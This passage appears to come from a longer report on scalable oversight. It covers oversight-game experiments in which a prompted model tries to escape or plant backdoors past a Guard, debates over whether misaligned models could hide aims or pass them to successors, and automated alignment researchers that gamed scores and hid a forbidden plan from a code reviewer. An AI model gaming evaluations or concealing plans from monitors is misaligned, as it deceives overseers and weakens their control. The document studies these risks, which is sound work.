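The last column is for a final model rated 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. With a gap that size, people on Chatbot Arena would prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times out of 11. Success rates fell further as the gap widened. Debate has the highest success rate in the table, but its result is the closest to having no oversight at all, because a judge who picked sides at random would be right 50% of the time.

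In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the steps' probabilities of success multiply. Suppose the final model is 600 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each extra point adds one point to a model's rating, both as overseer and as the model being overseen. The table shows the chance that the chain succeeds if the oversight game favours one side when the two models are equally capable.

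| Steps | Game favours the overseer by 400 points | Game favours the other model by 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 41% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 44% | 0.08% |
| 4 | 43% | 0.02% |

If the game favours the overseer, smaller steps help up to a point. If it favours the other model, each step will probably fail, so the developer does best to take only one. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight tasks that favour the overseer and in which greater capability helps the overseer more than the model it watches.

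The backdoor game shows that ratings can rise for reasons other than skill at escaping detection. More capable Houdinis won more often because they were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those from less capable models.

The percentages are much less reliable than the general pattern. Engels and colleagues measured single games and calculated the results for chains from them, assuming that each step is independent. Real failures could be linked, as in the voting example. Houdini misbehaved only because the prompt told it to, and a model that role-plays an escape may be unable to carry one out.

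The experiment also used a single model as the Guard in most games. In iterated amplification, the overseer is a person with many copies of a model, and this extra computation might give the overseer the advantage it needs. The results do not show how large that advantage would be, or whether it would still be enough as the model in training improved.

Even a high success rate may not be enough if developers have to succeed with every new generation. If oversight fails with probability p each time, and any failure is permanent, the number of generations until the odds of having avoided failure fall to even is:

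log(0.5) / log(1 − p)

With a 5% chance of failure and a new generation every six months, this would take less than seven years.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that aligning very capable AI is extremely difficult, disputed most of the inductive argument in *Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal* (2018). One objection was that combining trustworthy agents does not necessarily produce a trustworthy system. Christiano replied that he was not relying on a general rule that it does. He was optimistic because he thought nothing in the process would push the system towards bad aims.

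That reply addresses deliberate harm better than it addresses failures to notice a problem. In Xu and colleagues' test, subtask delegation failed on every deception item, and this did not require any part of the system to have bad aims.

Yudkowsky also doubted that such a team could become capable enough. He asked how agents that each understood only arithmetic could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. Christiano thought this was a question for experiments. Later experiments have shown that dividing a task can help considerably, but they have not tested whether agents working this way can produce an idea that none of them could have had alone.

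Another objection was that a model trained to imitate a trustworthy person may not be safe. A perfect imitation would be as safe as the person, but Yudkowsky thought that producing one would be harder than building a superintelligence. An imperfect imitation could differ from the person in dangerous ways. A developer can check whether a model's output has a desired property, but it is much harder to check that training didn't also add something harmful that the output does not reveal.

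Christiano replied that he was not counting on perfect imitation. He wanted an overseer that was more capable than the model in training and could understand what that model was doing. He also wanted training methods that aim to prevent the worst behaviour, not just improve the average. The experiment with number lists supports Yudkowsky's concern, since the student picked up the owl preference from numbers that looked harmless. It doesn't refute Christiano's reply, because the researchers filtered only the numbers and did not have a stronger overseer inspect the student.

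Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether small faults in a model's aims would grow. Christiano has argued that a model that wants people to stay in control would help them find and correct its faults, including faults in how much it wants this, so aims that started close enough to the right ones would improve over time. Yudkowsky thinks a capable agent would not naturally be open to correction, because almost any goal gives it a reason to resist having that goal changed.

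In August 2026, Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Irving is the co-inventor of AI safety via debate and chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opened by suggesting that aligning superintelligent systems is beyond current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement, and the two then discussed scalable oversight in depth.

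Irving is optimistic but does not think the existing experiments have settled the question. In an online comment about obfuscated arguments, Irving wrote that later studies of scalable oversight had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". Irving hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets that test for the problem directly.

### Hubinger's case that the hard part is still ahead

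Evan Hubinger of Anthropic views present models more favourably than Yudkowsky does, but is still very worried about later ones. Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were fairly well aligned, and that people could still read a transcript, understand what the model had done, and fix any problem they found. The problem becomes hard when a model's work is too complex, or its faults too subtle, for people to do this.

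Hubinger similarly argues that the misaligned models researchers had already found were easy to catch, because they tended to write their bad intentions into their reasoning or behave badly in staged tests. More capable models may be better at hiding their aims. Hubinger was most concerned about training models on long tasks that reward them for gaining resources and influence, such as running a business for profit, because developers had so far done little such training.

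A reader replied with a modern version of the inductive argument, in which an aligned model can help to align the next. The reader argued that the next model is only slightly more capable than its overseer, and is less capable for most of its training. The reader thought that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, showed that the first step had worked, and that sandwiching experiments showed that the next step could work.

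Other readers challenged both claims. Hubinger had written that if Claude 3 Opus and an ordinary person each developed their values through reflection, the choice between the two sets of values would be close, and Claude's might be better. One critic thought the model had come at most a millionth of the way there. Another pointed out that people and models in the sandwiching experiments had complementary skills, so a team of both could outperform the model alone. That advantage may disappear once models are better than people at nearly everything.

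Hubinger agreed that this kind of chain was the main plan and had a reasonable chance of working, but gave two reasons for doubt. A misaligned model that helps to design its successor could pass on its own aims. Even if it could not take power itself, it could leave that to a more capable later model. The gap between generations might also be growing, which would make each step harder than the last.

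Whether the gaps are growing depends on how capability is measured. Hubinger pointed to METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete, which have risen exponentially. A commenter who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, replied that this index and Chatbot Arena ratings had risen roughly in a straight line. Under the formula that Engels and colleagues used, a Guard with a 400-point advantage has a 76% chance of winning against a model 200 points more capable and a 50% chance against one 400 points more capable. It is unclear which measure of capability best predicts how hard a model is to oversee.

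Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe below 50% for each of these routes to misalignment, and noted that Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review. At the time, the company had not needed to find out whether the chain works without that review.

### What Christiano expects now

Christiano has also become more worried that there may be little time. In a November interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity in that year at closer to 10% than 1%.

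According to Patel's introduction, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better, although multiplying their chances of failure would understate the risk if they could all fail for the same reason.

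According to the same summary, the hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves while their capabilities are growing rapidly. Models would then both supervise their successors and invent the methods for doing so. The first overseer would have to trust a model's research as well as its answers.

### Models that do the alignment research

Models can already do some of this research very well. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around safety training. For each kind, five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and checked the model's score.

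The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed. The researchers took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but none on the third scored zero. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the copies. The best-scoring method for each problem also beat the untrained model on that benchmark, and methods chosen with the help of the hidden benchmark worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

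Twenty-eight safety researchers with at least a year's experience had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten problems. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. The result is impressive, but the comparison was uneven because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the copies of Claude made about 150 attempts at each problem and kept the best.

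Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the automated methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%. The best proposals differed much less, with Claude's performing 20% better than the best human one. Giving the copies of Claude a human idea to start from did not help, which suggests that their advantage came largely from testing many methods cheaply. Each copy cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

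The check for side effects was also weak. It excluded any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the tests were too small to detect a moderate loss. Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed because the check would usually reject only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tested something closer to one model helping to train the next. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap in an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training.

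This is direct evidence that a weaker model can help to align a stronger one, but the gap between the two was small. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scored 158. The early version had also already received some training in good behaviour. The result depends on the audit catching the problems that matter, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

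### When there is no score to improve

The paper version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), limits its conclusions to problems that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Benchmarks give the automated researchers something close to ground truth, so a proposed method that does not work scores poorly even if the explanation for it is convincing.

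Without a reliable score, somebody has to judge the research itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this judgement could fail even if no model sabotages the work. Important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to supervise, such as deciding whether a body of evidence shows that the next model is safe. If people and models make the same systematic errors on these tasks, they may approve a flawed safety case. They would then train or release an unsafe model, believing they had solved the problem. If the research had found no solution, they would at least be aware of the danger.

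Even good scores can be misleading. In the April 2026 study of weak-to-strong training by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, some copies worked out the hidden correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking how their score changed. Others tried many random starting points and kept the result that happened to score best. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when one loophole was fixed, the copies found others.

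Cheating was less common in the August study. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly from copies that reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. A few tried to hide a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed their code. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the reviewer and the model that confirmed the cheating were both Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the automated researchers, so they might share its blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

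Some failures would also take much longer to measure. If each attempt takes half an hour of training, 150 attempts take 75 hours on one processor. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked for a week, 150 tests run one after another would take almost three years. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. New or very rare failures may have no benchmark.

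Human judgement is not yet a good substitute for the missing scores, because even the experienced researchers in Baig and colleagues' test often disagreed about which proposal was better. An automated researcher trained to satisfy such judges would get a noisy signal about which research is good, and could learn to write proposals that exploit the judges' shared mistakes.
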